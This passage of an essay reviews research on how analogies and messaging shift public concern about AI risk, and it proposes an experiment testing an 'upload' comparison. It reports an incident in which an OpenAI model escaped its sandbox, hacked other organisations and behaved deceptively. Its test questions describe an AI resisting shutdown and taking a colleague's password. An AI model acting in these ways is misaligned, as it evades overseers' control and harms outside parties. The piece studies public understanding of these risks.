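Hou and colleagues compared human-like words with mechanical ones, a much smaller change than replacing a human mind with an alien one. Comments on Alexander's experiment suggest that an alien mind can put readers off for opposite reasons. One commenter found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if it wanted to turn the universe into paperclips. Another, who had grown up on science fiction, stopped reading an essay that assumed they would expect a clever machine to see that paperclips were pointless. An upload might help the first commenter accept that a machine could be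 intelligent, but it wouldn't explain how an intelligent machine could want paperclips.

Researchers have been testing for longer whether comparisons change what people want done about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, built on earlier experiments in which readers suggested different solutions depending on whether a text called crime a beast or a virus. People who read about a beast were more likely to favour measures such as police patrols, while those who read about a virus leaned towards social reform.

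Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that called crime a problem, and in the first two experiments they also measured opinions before people read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment. Reading about crime did make people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. In the second experiment, the average preference for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2.

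Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they argued that people's view of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed. People saw the schemes as a form of enforcement in 2011, but as closer to social reform by 2014. When they reclassified that option, a small effect reappeared in the data from the largest of the four follow-up experiments, and they also found one in a new experiment of their own. They then tested 521 people with only two options, police patrols and education reform. Among people who read crime described as a beast, 61.0 percent favoured patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read it described as a virus.

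This second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies neighbourhood watch. Still, the difference was a modest 7.6 percentage points, while support for patrols in the same experiment was 22 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. A metaphor may shift some people's preferences a little, but the crime experiments give no reason to expect one comparison to transform a listener's views on AI policy.

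An upload story might have a larger effect than a single word because it is longer and the listener has to reason from the comparison. It could also be tested against many other analogies. LawAI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports on metaphors from more than 12,000 Americans. Such surveys can show how people already think about AI, but not whether a new metaphor would change their minds.

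### Newcomers and experts

People who know little about AI risk may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk on the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies faced little outside interference. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

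These results come with large caveats because the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped write the study. Alexander had found less difference between newcomers and others. His readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the overall average of 0.5.

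Kestin and Soares suggest that the two experts may have become less worried because Kestin asked whether learning from human data might make language models easier to align. If so, how human these systems are matters to informed listeners, but two people are far too few to tell.

Specialists may also start with a different picture of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that humans could always switch off, while others expected future systems to be agents that might resist control.

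Only 21 percent of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some who agreed may have known the argument without knowing its name, and others may have been thinking of animals or people. Testing whether an explanation has worked would therefore require asking people for their reasons as well as their conclusions.

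Field found that people who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. Field thought unfamiliarity might explain some of the scepticism, but people who are already worried have more reason to read that literature. Field gave participants either one of three texts about technological danger or a WIRED article that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction. None of the danger texts had a clear effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of around 0.85 standard deviations or more.

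The example of an upload may be especially unhelpful for persuading someone who thinks of AI as a tool, because the example starts with a mind that has its own goals. They could agree that an upload would be dangerous and still see no reason to fear a more capable tool.

### Jobs, children and a real incident

Campaigners often care more about getting people to act than about helping them understand. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

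The team thinks people respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. That would be at least as much of a problem for a story about a scanned brain as for one about extinction. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still make people more concerned than they were before. Someone can also sign a petition to protect jobs without learning anything about why an AI might resist being switched off.

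A real incident may make a catastrophe easier to believe in. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

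Details then emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in the second script with the incident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

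The report gives no sample size or numerical effect, and Engagious made other changes to the script between rounds. Participants may also have reacted to news they heard elsewhere. The result is encouraging for people who prefer evidence to thought experiments, but a proper test would show each script to a separate, randomly chosen group at the same time.

Using a true story also didn't stop people from thinking of fictional machines. Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several other films. This might be because the new script admitted that AI risk sounded like science fiction. Listeners who picture the Terminator are still imagining AI as a villain, even if a real example brought the film to mind.

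Public alarm grew in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that his warning drew 142 million views on X alone. The head of Anthropic's alignment research, who remained at the company, responded that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was more than 10 percent. Politicians from both parties then called for action. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had strongly favoured racing China to build AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

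As Axios noted, Amodei and others had been giving similar warnings for years. An employee who quits may be more believable than a chief executive who warns of disaster while spending billions to build the technology. But Washington was already nervous about the Hugging Face incident, so we can't tell how much of the alarm came from the resignation. View counts on X also don't show how many people changed their minds, or what they now believe an AI might do.

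### Testing an upload against the alternatives

None of these studies isolated the effect of comparing AI to an uploaded human. A good experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four texts of equal length. The first would describe a fast upload with many copies. The second would describe a non-human optimiser, such as the machine that lists prime numbers, with the same speed and number of copies. The third would describe the Hugging Face incident, and the fourth would be unrelated to AI.

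Several writers should each produce a version of every text, since one group might otherwise do better only because its text was better written. The first two texts should also make the same claims about what the machine can do, so that they differ mainly in what kind of mind it has. All participants should use the same answer format, ideally typed numbers, since sliders and buttons can affect the results.

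The researchers would measure concern and support for regulation, but the more important questions would test understanding. Participants would have to apply what they had read to an AI system that learned from data, using questions like these:

| Question about a trained system | Good answer | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Why might it resist being switched off? | It couldn't finish its task | It would be afraid to die |
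| It took a colleague's password to finish a job. What would help? | Restrict its access and check its work | Make it feel like part of the team |
| It has behaved well for a year. Can we trust the next version? | Only after new tests | Yes, because it has a good character |
| Could it be dangerous with only human-level ability? | Yes, if many fast copies worked together | No, it would have to be a genius |

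Comparing AI to an upload should help participants with the last question but may cause mistakes on the first three. Including both kinds makes the test fair to people who use the comparison and to its critics. Participants should also explain some answers in their own words, and graders shouldn't know which text each participant read.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, the usual formula for the size of each group is

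$$n = \frac{2(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{d^2} = \frac{2(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 393$$

The two values of $z$ set the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent and the chance of detecting a real difference of this size at 80 percent. Four groups would therefore need about 1,572 people. But four groups form six pairs, and testing every pair raises the chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent among the six tests to offset this would require about 606 people per group, or 2,424 in total.

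The researchers should ask the same questions again a month later. About 35 percent of Alexander's participants didn't return for his second survey. At that rate, each group of 606 people would shrink to about 392, which is almost enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any one pair of groups.

If the upload text produced as much concern as the other two AI texts but more of the listed mistakes, speakers would have a good reason to choose a different example. If it produced fewer mistakes than the non-human optimiser, the objection that uploads mislead people would be much weaker, at least for ordinary readers. Researchers could also test a version that warns readers, as Herd recommends, that an AI may lack a human conscience. That version might keep the upload's advantages and prevent some of the mistakes.
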